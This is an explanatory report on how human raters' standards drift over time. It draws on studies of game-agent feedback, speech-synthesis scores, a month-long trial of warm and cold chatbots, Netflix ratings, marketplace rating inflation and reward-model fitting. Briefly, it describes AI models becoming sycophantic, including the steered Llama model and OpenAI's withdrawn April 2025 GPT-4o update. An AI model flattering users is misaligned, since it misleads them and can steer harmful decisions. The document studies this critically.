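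The same remedy works whatever the cause, as long as the standard changes slowly. Ji and Chen take ten consecutive ratings, which cover five seconds, and turn them into 45 pairwise comparisons. If a person gives one clip 0.5 and another 0.2, the first is preferred. If the ratings differ by less than 5% of the full range, the pair counts as a tie. They fit a reward model to these comparisons with the Bradley–Terry formula. A person who has become half a point harsher by minute nine lowers both ratings in a late pair, so the comparison comes out the same. The method never directly compares an early clip with a late one, so the reward model can relate them only through features they share.

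After the people stopped giving ratings, the agents continued to train on the reward models. Ji and Chen compared their method with GUIDE, an earlier system that fits a reward model directly to the raw ratings. With feedback from the 15 people who scored best on cognitive tests, the new method produced better agents than GUIDE in all three games. With feedback from all 50 people, it did slightly worse than GUIDE in the treasure hunt. When Ji and Chen combined the 50 reward models by voting on each pair, the agents did best in every game, and in the treasure hunt and hide and seek they beat agents trained on an expert-designed reward. Voting mainly deals with differences between people, but would not correct a change that they all share.

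The result most relevant to drift is that the agents got worse when Ji and Chen removed the five-second window and compared clips from across the whole session. This fits the idea that a person's ratings are more comparable over seconds than over minutes, although they ran this test only with the 15 best scorers.

For a developer of AI assistants, the closest equivalent would be to compare only ratings that one person gave in the same session. The January letter that earned a 6 would then be compared only with other January letters. Nobody has shown that this works as well for text as for games, and a session of rating letters is long enough for the contrast effects described in the previous section to occur within it.

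### Old voices beside new ones

Speech synthesis offers a more direct test of whether people rate old output lower once better output exists. For years, researchers have asked listeners to rate the naturalness of artificial voices from 1 to 5, and they have kept the recordings. The average rating is called the mean opinion score.

In *Back to the Future*, Le Maguer, King and Harte (2022) ran a new listening test on the best example of each older technology from the 2013 Blizzard Challenge, a recurring speech synthesis competition, alongside four modern systems. The old systems scored one point lower on the 1-to-5 scale than they had in 2013, but their ranking relative to one another stayed the same.

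The listeners nine years apart were different people, so the drop is not rater drift in the strict sense. It could come from hearing the old voices next to better ones in the same test, or from years of living with better voices in phones and cars. ADAPT Centre's *Innovative Research Sheds Light on Limitations of Popular Evaluation Metric* reports that the same researchers later ran four listening tests based on the 2013 challenge and found that scores were sensitive to the presence of better and worse systems. This effect of comparison accounts for at least part of the drop, though everyday experience may also have contributed.

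Cooper and Yamagishi (2021), in *How do Voices from Past Speech Synthesis Challenges Compare Today?*, collected recordings of 187 systems, including natural human speech, from competitions between 2008 and 2020 and from a more recent software toolkit. They asked 304 listeners to rate one recording from each system. Within each competition, the systems' new average scores correlated strongly with the old ones (0.91 to 0.98), but the scores had typically moved by 0.2 to 0.8 points.

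The typical difference in scores was 0.33 points for the 2008 competition and 0.77 for one held in 2018. If long exposure to better speech were the main cause, the oldest recordings should have shown the largest difference. The comparison is rough because the figures ignore the direction of the change and the new listeners were Japanese speakers rating English. Still, the result fits better with scores depending on the other voices in the test than with a standard that rises steadily over the years.

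Agreement was weaker for individual recordings, with correlations between 0.55 and 0.87. Part of this weaker agreement is noise, since only eight people heard each set of recordings in the new test. But a reward model learns from individual outputs, so the close agreement between system averages overstates how well old labels remain valid.

### Near-ties and votes on fixed models

Comparisons cancel out a general rise in raters' standards, so a developer might look instead at how often raters find two answers almost equally good. When Meta trained its Llama 2 chat models in 2023, it collected comparisons in weekly batches, and raters marked a growing share of pairs as nearly tied or uncertain as the models improved. The raters may have become harder to impress, but the share could also have grown without any change in their standards, because both answers in a pair came from better models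 and two good answers are harder to tell apart than a good one and a bad one. The batch figures can't separate these explanations because raters judged new answers each week.

Public comparison sites, where visitors vote between answers from two anonymous models, could provide a cleaner test if both models stay unchanged. Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of votes in January and 50% in June. Either the visitors or their questions must have changed. If visitors had come to expect more of every answer, A's share would have stayed at about 60%. They might instead have tired of A's style, or they might now ask harder questions, which B handles better. An analyst would need to compare votes on similar questions, ideally from the same visitors, before attributing the change to taste.

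## How liking for an assistant's manner fades with repeated use

People who use one assistant every day may tire of its manner even if its help stays just as good. The best evidence for this is a four-week trial with about 2,000 British adults. Some older psychology research helps interpret the trial's results, because repetition can increase liking as well as reduce it.

### Adaptation and mere exposure

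In 1971 the psychologists Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell proposed that people react briefly to good and bad events and then return to neutral, which they called the hedonic treadmill. In *Lottery winners and accident victims* (1978), Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman compared 22 major lottery winners with 22 people who had not won and 29 people paralysed in accidents. The winners were no happier than the non-winners and took less pleasure in everyday events. The researchers had predicted this, reasoning that ordinary pleasures would seem small next to the thrill of winning and that the new pleasures money buys would wear off. These two processes correspond to the moving reference point and the fading pleasure in the boiler example.

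The study became a classic even though its evidence was weak. With 22 people in each group, chance alone moves the difference between the averages by about 0.3 standard deviations, so the study could easily have missed a moderate gain in happiness. The accident victims had also not fully adapted. In *Beyond the Hedonic Treadmill*, Diener, Lucas and Scollon (2006) re-examined the figures and found that the victims were about 0.75 standard deviations less happy than the comparison group, which most psychologists would call a large difference.

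Studies that follow the same people for years find that adaptation is often partial. In German data that Diener and colleagues review, marriage raised satisfaction only briefly on average, but widows and widowers took about eight years to recover most of their former satisfaction, and people who divorced or lost their jobs reported long-lasting changes. People with the most severe disabilities were 1.2 standard deviations less satisfied than before and recovered very little afterward. Money can have lasting effects too. In *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) surveyed Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after a major draw. Winners of large prizes were still more satisfied with their lives, and the gain showed no sign of shrinking. The effect on happiness was significantly smaller, so how people judge their lives can change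 more than how they feel.

*Scale Norming Undermines the Use of Life Satisfaction Scale Data* argues that long-running surveys like these may overestimate adaptation because people recalibrate how they use the scale. In graphs that traced people's satisfaction over ten years, only 147 of the 1,127 people with enough ups and downs met even a loose definition of adaptation.

Repetition can also make people like something more, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect. In *The mere exposure effect depends on an odor's initial pleasantness*, Delplanque, Coppin and colleagues (2015) had people smell the same odours in several sessions. Ratings of neutral and mildly pleasant odours rose, while ratings of unpleasant and very pleasant ones stayed the same. According to *Headlines win elections*, about 10 presentations reliably increase liking, but for some kinds of stimuli the effect turns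 negative, especially at 30 or more. *The Influence of Art Expertise and Training on Emotion and Preference Ratings* describes one explanation, which is that people first enjoy learning that something is harmless and then get bored, sooner if it is simple.

How liking changes may also depend on whether people judge an item each time they see it. *Aesthetic Processing Differences Between Representational and Defamiliarized Photographic Images* points out that mere-exposure studies usually show the items without asking for a judgement and collect ratings afterwards. Studies in which people judge the images every time tend to find that ratings fall. A paid AI rater judges everything she reads, so her situation is closer to that of the people who judge every time.

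### A month with a warm or a cold AI

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, wanted to vary how much an AI model behaves like a friend while changing as little else as possible. They used a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that they added to the model's internal representation of the text. If h is that representation at one layer of the model and v is the vector, the model continues its calculation with

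h + λv

where λ sets the strength. To find v, they collected pairs of answers to the same message. One answer in each pair sought a relationship, for example by joking, claiming feelings or taking a personal interest in the user, and the other stayed formal and distant. They adjusted v until adding it made the first kind of answer more probable and subtracting it made the second kind more probable. The trial used Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model from Meta, with λ at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. At 0 the model behaves as usual.

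A written instruction to be warm would have been simpler than steering, but users can override it. In simulations where the user asked for a different style halfway through, models under written instructions shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale of relationship-seeking, compared with less than 0.25 for models under strong steering. In a preliminary study, 297 people found the AI warmer as λ rose, and still coherent. But the vector also increased sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. The model's sycophancy score rose from 37% at a λ of −1.5 to 89% at 1.5, so participants who tired of the warm AI may have tired partly of its agreement.

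Of the 2,028 UK adults who signed up for the main trial, 1,996 had at least one conversation. They talked to their AI for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each person one value of λ, either emotional topics or debates about UK policy, and an AI with or without a memory of earlier conversations. After each conversation, participants rated the AI on three sliders from 0 to 100, which ran from boring to engaging, from "dislike" to "like" and from unhelpful to helpful. About 91% stayed until the end, and dropout rates were similar across groups.

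In the first session, participants found the warm AIs (λ above 0) 11 points more engaging than the cold ones (λ below 0). By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. The warm AIs' ratings fell by 0.17 points a session and the cold AIs' rose by 0.19, so more than half of the change came from people growing to like the cold AIs. That part looks more like mere exposure than adaptation.

Warmth still had an advantage after a month. A developer who collected ratings in the first session would correctly conclude that people find warm AIs more engaging, but would overestimate the difference almost threefold. Moderate warmth (λ = 0.5) was the most popular setting. When Kirk and colleagues measured 100 commercial and open models, the typical 2025 release scored about 0.28, so ordinary assistants are already on the warm side.

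Emotional conversations also lost some of their appeal. At first, participants rated them 2.6 points more engaging than policy debates, but this lead shrank by 0.22 points a session and at that rate would have disappeared after about 12 sessions.

By contrast, participants found the warm and cold AIs about equally helpful over the month, rating them 0.2 points apart, and this difference did not change significantly with time. Kirk and colleagues conclude that people got used to the warm AI's pleasant qualities but did not change their view of its usefulness. However, helpfulness ratings for emotional conversations fell relative to those for policy debates, by 0.28 points a session.

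The researchers paid the participants, but the participants were users of the AI who rated their own conversations with a single model. Professional raters, who usually see several models, may adapt more slowly to any one manner, or may tire of a manner that all the models share.

### Did pleasure fade, or did the scale change?

A general change in how participants used the sliders is unlikely to explain the difference between the groups. If everyone had grown stricter, or bored with the survey, ratings of both kinds of AI would have fallen, but they moved in opposite directions. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, and everyone answered the same questions equally often, so a shared change would cancel out when the groups are compared. The comparison on helpfulness also stayed steady, which is hard to reconcile with a general change in slider use.

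A change that differs between the groups is harder to rule out. People who talk to a warm AI every day may start to take warmth for granted and reserve the top of the scale for something warmer, while people with a cold AI may learn what to expect from it and rate it more generously. Helson's theory predicts this, because each person's reference point moves towards the AI they use. The helpfulness ratings provide little evidence about this possibility, because participants found the two kinds of AI about equally helpful, which left hardly any gap for a moving reference point to close.

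The participants' moods provide some independent evidence. Those who discussed emotional topics rated their mood immediately before and after each conversation. Warm AIs improved mood by an average of 2.5 points more than cold ones, but the improvement from warm AIs shrank by 0.12 points a session. With cold AIs, the decline was only 0.04 points a session and could have been chance. Participants didn't have to decide what "engaging" means to rate their mood, so this suggests that their pleasure really faded. But mood ratings are also self-reports, and finding a significant decline with warm AIs and an insignificant one with cold AIs does not establish that the two declines differ.

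Because participants had a new conversation each day, the trial also measured responses to a manner rather than to a fixed output, and those with a warm AI may have put less effort into later conversations. To tell the explanations apart, a researcher could show both groups the same two conversations, one warm and one cold, at the end of the month. People with a warm AI should rate both lower than the other group does if they had only raised their standards, but mainly the warm one if they had tired of warmth.

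### Liking less and wanting more

Research on addiction distinguishes liking, the pleasure something gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it out. The two usually go together, but a gambler may strongly want to play a game he no longer enjoys. Kirk and colleagues looked for a mild form of this split. Every Friday, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Agreement was 6 points higher with the warm AIs than with the cold ones. It rose by about 2 points a week across all groups, and more steeply with warmer AIs.

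This rise is weaker evidence of growing attachment than it looks, because most of it came in the final week. By then the conversations were ending for good, so raters responding to the same sentence were considering a bigger loss.

At the end of the month-long trial, participants could say goodbye to their AI or finish at once for the same pay, and 44% said goodbye. In a second trial by Kirk and colleagues, 1,506 other people had one session each. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after a single session, but the researchers did not assign people to the two trials at random, so this difference could have other causes. After a month, users of a warm AI rated their likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future about 6 points higher than users of a cold one did. In the single-session trial, the kind of AI made no detectable difference to this answer a month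 later. Those participants did not keep rating an AI over the month, so the second trial cannot show whether ratings of engagingness would have changed without daily use.

For individuals, the results were mixed. Kirk and colleagues estimated whether each person's liking and sadness rose or fell over the month:

| | Sadness at parting rose | Sadness at parting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
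| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

59% of participants liked their AI more as the month went on, and less than a quarter showed the split. The split was slightly more common with a warm AI, with about one more case for every 23 people who used a warm AI instead of a cold one. The classification depends only on the direction of each trend, so a tiny decline in liking counts as much as a steep one.

### Preferences that move towards the AI

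Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) worked with OpenAI on *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, a study in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The share who would choose an AI for personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. Participants answered the two questions separately, so they could choose both.

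The researchers assigned topics at random. The share of people choosing an AI rose from 31.6% to 43.2% among those who discussed personal matters and from 24.9% to 34.4% among those who talked about anything they liked, but stayed at about a fifth among those with impersonal topics. Everyone used ChatGPT daily, so the change seems to depend on what people talk about and not on use alone.

One reason for caution is that fewer than four in ten of the 2,539 people who enrolled were in the final analysis, mostly because the others missed surveys or daily sessions. People who disliked the conversations may have been more likely to leave. The topic groups also differed more at the start than groups of this size usually would by chance, possibly because different people dropped out of each. Shi and colleagues adjusted for starting preferences, but this cannot fully correct for who stayed. Participants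 also reported whom they would choose, and their actual choices may differ.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 US adults. Most discussed personal dilemmas in 12 sessions with a version of GPT-4o that was sycophantic, neutral or challenging, and the rest used no AI. Each week, participants rated how inclined they were to seek advice from their AI and from close friends and family. They still favoured friends and family, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a 7-point scale with the sycophantic AI than with the neutral one. This difference appeared early and persisted without growing further.

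Sycophancy did not lose its appeal as warmth did in the British trial, so the fading of one pleasant quality does not imply that all of them fade. Participants felt more understood by the sycophantic AI as the weeks went by, and other session ratings, such as how good the conversation made them feel, stayed flat or declined slightly. In the British trial, the feeling of being understood declined in every group, and faster with warmer AIs. The two studies used different models and questions, and Ibrahim and colleagues chose dilemmas in which the user was considering something unwise, where agreement may be especially welcome. Twelve sessions over three weeks may also be too few for boredom to set in.

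### How choice can rise while liking falls

A user can come to like an AI less and still choose it more often, because her choice also depends on the alternatives. Suppose she scores a chat with the AI at 2 and a call to a friend at 3, counting both pleasure and effort. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, she picks the AI about 27% of the time. A month later, she enjoys the AI a little less and scores it at 1.8, but calling the friend now seems like more effort, so she scores the call at 2.3. She now picks the AI about 38% of the time.

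Ibrahim and colleagues found some evidence for the second half of this example. People who had used the sycophantic AI were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people who had used the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a 7-point scale), although they spent just as much time with others. In a separate experiment, a single conversation with a sycophantic AI led people to expect that a friend or relative would take more effort to understand them. A very understanding AI may raise the reference point people use to judge their friends.

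People may also choose an AI more often because they have learned what it can do. In laboratory experiments by Shi and colleagues, people talked about an emotional experience for five minutes with either an AI or a stranger. Afterwards, 70% of those who talked to the AI would choose an AI next time, compared with 46% of those who talked to the stranger. Those who talked to the AI also rated it as more supportive than they had expected. They seem to have changed their minds because of new evidence, so craving isn't needed to explain the result. A person can learn that an AI gives good support while getting tired of its jokes.

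A developer who counts return visits may infer that users enjoy the assistant more every week, even as their ratings of individual conversations fall. Both records could be accurate, since they measure different things.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The company finished the release on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

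In a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. Its automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong.

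The episode shows how harmful it can be to rely on immediate reactions, but it does not by itself show that anyone adapted. To show adaptation, the same users would have to rate similar answers lower after more exposure, and OpenAI published no such ratings. The users who liked the update in the small test and those whose reactions led to its withdrawal may have been different people. Flattery can also do harm while remaining just as pleasant. A user might click thumbs-up when ChatGPT praises her plan to resign, then regret resigning once she has no job. Her opinion of the answer would have changed because she learned what the advice was worth, not because she got used to praise, and a rating collected some weeks later might have captured that change.

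## What recommender systems have learned from ratings that change over time

Film sites and online shops were learning from users' ratings long before ChatGPT had a thumbs-up button. Their recommender systems use ratings to predict what each person will like, and researchers have studied how those ratings change over the years. The people in these studies rated films, freelancers and other recommendations, and none of them were paid raters of AI outputs.

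### Six years of film ratings

Netflix released more than 100 million dated ratings for a public competition, the Netflix Prize. About 480,000 customers had rated 17,770 films from 1 to 5 stars between the end of 1999 and the end of 2005. In early 2004, the average rating jumped from about 3.4 to above 3.6 stars. *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics* (Koren, 2009) describes a model that allows for such changes, which became part of the winning entry.

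The model splits the predicted rating of film i by user u on day t into four parts:

rating = μ + b_u(t) + b_i(t) + q_i · p_u(t)

Here μ is the average of all ratings, b_u(t) is how generous the user is that day, and b_i(t) is how well liked the film is at the time. The last part, the interaction, measures how well the film suits this user. It multiplies a list of the film's characteristics, q_i, by a matching list of the user's tastes, p_u(t), and adds up the results. In Koren's example, the average is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* is half a star better than average, and Joe rates films 0.3 stars lower than most people, so the prediction is 3.9 before taking his tastes into account. Only μ and the film's characteristics stay fixed over time, the latter because a film does not change.

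Koren's model splits a user's generosity into a stable level, a gradual drift, and a separate adjustment for each day she rated anything. It also lets the spread of her ratings change. If she starts using more of the scale, a film that most people like may get an extra full star from her instead of an extra half star. Both changes resemble scale recalibration, and Koren gives the example of a user whose 3 stars used to mean "neutral" and now mean "dissatisfied".

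To see how much each change matters, he left out individual tastes and compared the errors on later ratings that the model had not seen:

| What the model includes | Error in stars |
|---|---|
| Fixed levels for users and films | 0.9799 |
| Also changes in films' popularity | 0.9771 |
| Also gradual drift in each user's generosity | 0.9731 |
| Also an adjustment for each user and day | 0.9605 |
| Also changes in the spread of each user's ratings | 0.9555 |

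The error is the root mean squared error, which gives extra weight to large mistakes. The reductions look small, but Netflix's own system, which did use individual tastes, had an error of 0.9514. Accounting for time also helped when tastes were included, reducing the error of Koren's best model from 0.8911 to 0.8799.

The daily adjustments reduced the error about three times as much as modeling gradual drift did. Koren noticed that the ratings a user gives on one day tend to cluster around a single value. This may reflect the user's mood, the influence of one rating on the next, or another household member using the account. According to the blog post *Netflix Prize* (2009), another competitor, Gavin Potter, found that users who had recently given high ratings tended to go on giving them. This looks like the assimilation in the machine translation ratings, though a good mood or a more generous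 household member using the account would produce the same pattern.

Koren tried discounting old ratings at many different rates to account for changing tastes and scales, and got the best predictions with no discount. People still like much of what they liked years ago, and old ratings also help show which films appeal to the same people. His model therefore keeps every rating and estimates what was different about the day the user gave it.

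### Better films, better matches or a new scale

Koren considered three explanations for the jump in 2004. First, most customers in the data gave their first rating in 2004 or later, and these newcomers might have been easier to please. He rejected this because people who had been rating films since before 2003 also became more generous. Second, Netflix might have become better at recommending films that suited each customer, which would raise the interaction part of the model. Third, what customers meant by a given number of stars might have changed, which would raise the other parts, known together as the baseline.

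Both seem to have happened. The interaction part rose steadily from early 2004, while the baseline made a single, smaller jump. Koren suggests that Netflix may have changed the labels on its stars, so that 5 stars went from meaning something like "superb movie" to "loved it", but he had no record of such a change.

The baseline could have jumped because users became more generous or because films became better liked, and the model fits the ratings equally well either way. Adding 0.1 to every user's generosity and subtracting 0.1 from every film's popularity leaves all the predictions the same. This hardly matters for Netflix, since thousands of old films are unlikely to have become better liked in the same month, but it would matter for an AI assistant, whose answers may all improve at once.

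Ratings also rose as films got older. Here the interaction part kept rising, but the baseline stopped rising among films at least 1,500 days past their first rating. Koren concludes that people will watch a new film even if it doesn't quite suit them but choose an old one more carefully, so the average went up because different people were rating the films.

### Films rated in bulk

In *The BellKor Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize* (2009), Koren reports his teammates' finding that films got different ratings on days when a user rated many films than on days when she rated only a few. Adjusting each film's level for the number of ratings the user gave that day cut the error from 0.9555 to 0.9278, a larger reduction than all the changes over time in the table combined.

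His explanation is that people who rate in bulk usually do so long after watching. People who loved a popular film remember it and rate it, while those who disliked it have forgotten it, so its bulk ratings are higher than its ordinary ones. A notoriously bad film gets lower bulk ratings because people who hated it remember it as a warning, while those who quite enjoyed it do not think of it.

Two observations support this explanation. The adjustment helped when Koren applied it to films but not when he applied it to users, so people don't simply become kinder or harsher when they rate a lot. Most of the benefit also disappeared once the model accounted for each user's tastes, presumably because those tastes already predicted who would like the film. Koren still calls his explanation a hypothesis, and notes that Netflix might have records of how long customers waited to rate a film after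 watching it. If he is right, a film's average rating can change because of how people rate, even though nobody has changed their mind about the film.

### Asking the same person again

The Netflix data contain at most one rating of a film from each user, so they cannot show whether people change their ratings. In *Is seeing believing?* (2003), Cosley and colleagues studied repeat ratings on the film site MovieLens. A University of Michigan lecture summarises the result as 60% consistency when people rated the same films again.

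This much inconsistency limits how accurate predictions can be. Suppose 60% of the ratings stay the same and 40% move by one star, half of them up and half down. If each rating is a stable opinion plus independent noise, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.45 stars. Even a model that predicted everyone's stable opinion exactly would have a root-mean-square error of that size.

The 60% figure does not measure drift, however. If all the changed ratings had moved down by one star, consistency would still be 60%, but the average would have fallen by 0.4 stars.

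Consistency also depends on what people see while they rate. Users were more consistent when the site showed an accurate prediction of their rating, and they tended to rate towards whatever prediction they saw. A person rating AI outputs who sees their own earlier score, or a score from a reward model, may therefore look more consistent than they are.

### Rating inflation in online marketplaces

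The clearest case of rating standards changing outside the laboratory comes from a website where employers hire freelancers for jobs such as programming and data entry. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020) found that the share of jobs earning a perfect 5 stars rose from 33% to 85% in six years. Average ratings also rose in four other marketplaces, including one for holiday homes. Freelancers may have improved, or employers may have started giving more stars for the same work.

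To separate these explanations, the researchers used a measure of satisfaction that was less likely to inflate, the comments employers wrote alongside their ratings. They trained a model on comments from a short early period to predict the number of stars from the text, then applied it to later comments. Average ratings rose from 3.96 to 4.86 stars between 2006 and 2016, but the model predicted an average of only 4.25 stars from the later comments. About two thirds of the rise was therefore inflation. Employers also gave more stars when they used the same words. Those who called the work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

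The exact share depends on the analysis. *Reputation in the Long-Run*, a 2017 draft by the same researchers, attributed at least 35–45% of the rise to lower standards. The published version of *Reputation Inflation* (2022) says only that "much of" the rise was inflation. The comments may also have become more flattering, in which case the method underestimates the inflation.

Private ratings support the same conclusion. For a while, the site also asked employers for a rating that freelancers and other employers would not see. Over nine months, the private ratings fell while the public ratings of the same jobs rose slightly. Of the employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire the freelancer again, 28% gave at least 4 stars in public.

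Filippas and colleagues argue that employers inflate ratings because a bad one hurts the freelancer. In their model, an employer who is unhappy with the work hides it if

b ≤ c × Δw

where b is the value she places on being honest, Δw is the income the freelancer loses from a bad rating, and c is the share of this loss that she feels herself, through guilt or fear of complaints. In March 2015 the site announced that it would publish averages of the private ratings, updated only after every five new ones so that freelancers could not tell who had given which. The private ratings began to rise at once, while the tone of the written comments hardly changed. Employers had little reason to fear retaliation, so it seems that many simply did not want to harm the freelancer.

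Concern for a worker's livelihood should be a weak motive for inflating scores when people rate a chatbot. But the marketplaces show that standards can fall for years without any change in how people experience the work, whereas we might expect standards to rise among raters who get used to better answers.

### Tastes that recommendations change

Koren's model describes how a user's tastes change but does not say why. In some cases, the recommendations themselves may be the cause. Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, turned three findings from psychology into equations for this. They represent a user's tastes at time t as a preference vector π, a list with one number for each characteristic of the content. An item has a matching list v, and the user's rating is the product of the two lists, π · v, plus noise. After each item,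 her tastes change by one of three rules:

- Mere exposure: new π = π + γ(v − π)
- Operant conditioning: new π = π + γ|s|(sign(s)v − π)
- Hedonic adaptation: new π = π + γ(π₀ − π)

In each rule, γ is between 0 and 1 and sets the speed of change. Under mere exposure, a user's tastes move towards whatever she sees. Suppose Alice mildly dislikes sport and likes music, with a preference vector of (−0.2, 0.8). The site shows her a sports clip, (1, 0), and γ is 0.1. Her taste for sport moves a tenth of the way from −0.2 to 1, to −0.08, and her taste for music drops to 0.72. After a second sports clip the numbers are 0.03 and 0.65, so she now slightly likes sport. Real effects may be slower. In one experiment that Curmei and colleagues review, each additional exposure to a product design raised its rating by 0.2 points on a 7-point scale, but by only 0.03 when the design drew attention to its own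 unfamiliarity.

Operant conditioning means that people do more of what has rewarded them. In the rule, s is Alice's surprise, positive if she enjoys a clip more than she expected from her recent ratings and negative if she enjoys it less. A pleasant surprise moves her tastes towards the clip, and a disappointment moves them away. Her expectation works like the reference point in Helson's theory, except that here it changes her tastes as well as her rating. When the simulated site always recommended the item with the highest predicted rating, users grew more enthusiastic about it until it no longer surprised them, lost interest in everything for a while, and then started again with something else. Curmei and colleagues know of no psychological evidence for such cycles and suggest they may reveal a weakness in the rule.

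Under hedonic adaptation, Alice's tastes drift back to a fixed baseline π₀, whatever she sees. If that baseline is her original (−0.2, 0.8), her new liking for sport will fade. This is narrower than the hedonic adaptation in the boiler example. A user at her baseline stays there however often the site shows her the same clip, so this rule alone cannot make her tire of it. Yet the experiments that Curmei and colleagues cite in support are about tiring of things. In one, people's enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points on a 100-point scale between the tenth second and the end of the first minute.

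The most useful result is that the better of two recommenders can depend on whether users' tastes change. Two common measures of a recommender are engagement, which here means the average rating, and diversity, which is how evenly the user's viewing is spread over different items. If tastes are fixed, a softmax rule gives the best trade-off between the two. It recommends items at random but strongly favours those with high predicted ratings. Curmei and colleagues compared softmax with a rule that recommends only items in the direction the user's tastes have just moved. The new rule did worse when tastes were fixed, but it beat softmax on both engagement and diversity when tastes followed the mere exposure rule.

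The system did so by deliberately pushing users' tastes in circles. Users saw a wide variety of items and liked each one because the system had just trained them to. Someone who looked only at the two measures would prefer this system, although most users would probably object if they knew what it did.

Curmei and colleagues did not fit any of these rules to real data and do not claim that the rules would fit well. The rules also make no distinction between seeing an item recommended and watching it. The simulation shows that ratings can rise because a system has changed its users, but not how often this happens.

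### Boredom that goes away

Boredom is a better-known problem for recommenders, and unlike a change in standards, it may disappear after a break. *Fighting Boredom in Recommender Systems with Linear Reinforcement Learning* (2018) assumes that a user may tire of one kind of recommendation and regain interest after enough time. The best choice therefore depends on what the system has recommended recently, so no fixed choice is best.

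Zvi and Kaminka (2026), in *Learning User Boredom Constraints in Sequential Recommender Systems*, developed algorithms that learn how long to wait before repeating a recommendation. The algorithms estimate a separate boredom threshold for each user and item before learning how much the user likes the item. This order matters because someone may refuse a favourite song if she has just heard it. In an evaluation with user data from a commercial system, the method produced longer sessions, though session length does not measure pleasure. Boredom could also be mistaken for dislike when users rate an assistant's jokes. A low rating could mean that the user dislikes that kind of joke or that she has already heard three today.

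People differ in how much variety they want. GroupLens' *Re-think about Top-N Recommendation List* tested replacing the films at the top of a MovieLens user's list with others during a single visit. More users switched this feature off, but users who had it were more active on the site.

PsyPost's *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests* describes work by a researcher named Knight, who argues that tastes in art evolve over several years. A trial of a few weeks would miss most of that change.

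### Chosen and assigned ratings

Recommender users mostly choose what they rate, but an employer assigns outputs to paid AI raters. The rise in ratings for older films came from users' choices, and so did the bulk-rating effect, if Koren's explanation is right. Neither effect should appear when raters must judge every output they receive.

Both could affect feedback from an assistant's users, who choose whether to click a thumbs-up button. Suppose 100 users rate an assistant, half at 5 and half at 3, for an average of 4. A month later, everyone likes it half a point less, and 40 of those who gave it a 3 have stopped rating. The average rises to about 4.2, which a developer would see as growing satisfaction even though every user is less satisfied.

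Assigned ratings have a different weakness in that few people judge the same output. Netflix had more than 5,000 ratings per film on average, from people who joined at different times, so Koren could compare how longtime and new customers rated the same films. An AI model writes new answers every week, and often only one person judges each. If ratings rise from 4 to 5, his formula fits equally well whether the answers improved or the rater became more generous. To tell which happened, a developer needs several raters to judge some of the same answers at different times.

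The comment test from the freelancer marketplace would be easier to transfer. Many raters could write a sentence explaining each score. A developer could train a model to predict January's scores from January's comments, then apply it to June's comments. If the rater calls the boiler letter "clear and polite" in both months but gives it a 6 and then a 4, her use of the scale has probably changed. If her June comment complains about the missing deadline, she has probably changed her mind. The test would miss a change in what she means by "clear", just as it missed any inflation in the employers' praise.

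## What a reward model learns from drifting labels

When a developer trains a reward model on a rater's judgements from both January and June, the format of the judgements determines how much the rater's change affects the model. Comparisons completely remove the effect of some kinds of drift but don't reduce the effect of others at all.

### What a comparison cancels

Helson's formula is rating = a + b(q − ρ). When a rater judges letters A and B against the same reference point ρ, both a and ρ cancel, and the ratings differ by b(q_A − q_B). If her choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with these ratings as the scores, she picks A with probability σ(b(q_A − q_B)). That probability stays the same if her standards have risen by two points since January, or if she now gives every letter one point less, but it still depends on b. If b falls from 1 to 0.5, she picks a letter that is one point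 better 62% of the time instead of 73%, and the reward model learns a smaller gap between the letters, though still in the right direction.

Ratings from different months do not share a reference point, so pooling them can rank a better letter below a worse one. Suppose a rater gives a 4 to a letter at her reference point and adds one point for each unit of quality above it. In January her reference point is 3, and she gives a letter of quality 4 a rating of 5. By June her reference point is 5.5, and she gives a letter of quality 6 a rating of only 4.5.

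A developer can train a reward model directly on ratings. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) did this in *Peering Through Preferences*, rescaling the ratings to between 0 and 1 and fitting the model to the results. Suppose the training data contain January letters of quality 3, 4 and 5, rated 4, 5 and 6, and June letters of quality 5, 6 and 7, rated 3.5, 4.5 and 5.5. Within each month, ratings rise by one point per point of quality. But the best-fitting straight line through all six letters rises by only a quarter of a point per point of quality.

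A more flexible reward model could make a worse error by penalising a newer assistant's style because the rater's standards rose while she was reading its letters. If June's letters have shorter paragraphs because they come from a newer assistant, the reward model can fit all six ratings perfectly by valuing quality correctly and subtracting 2.5 points for short paragraphs. Comparing only ratings from the same session, as Ji and Chen did with game clips, avoids both errors.

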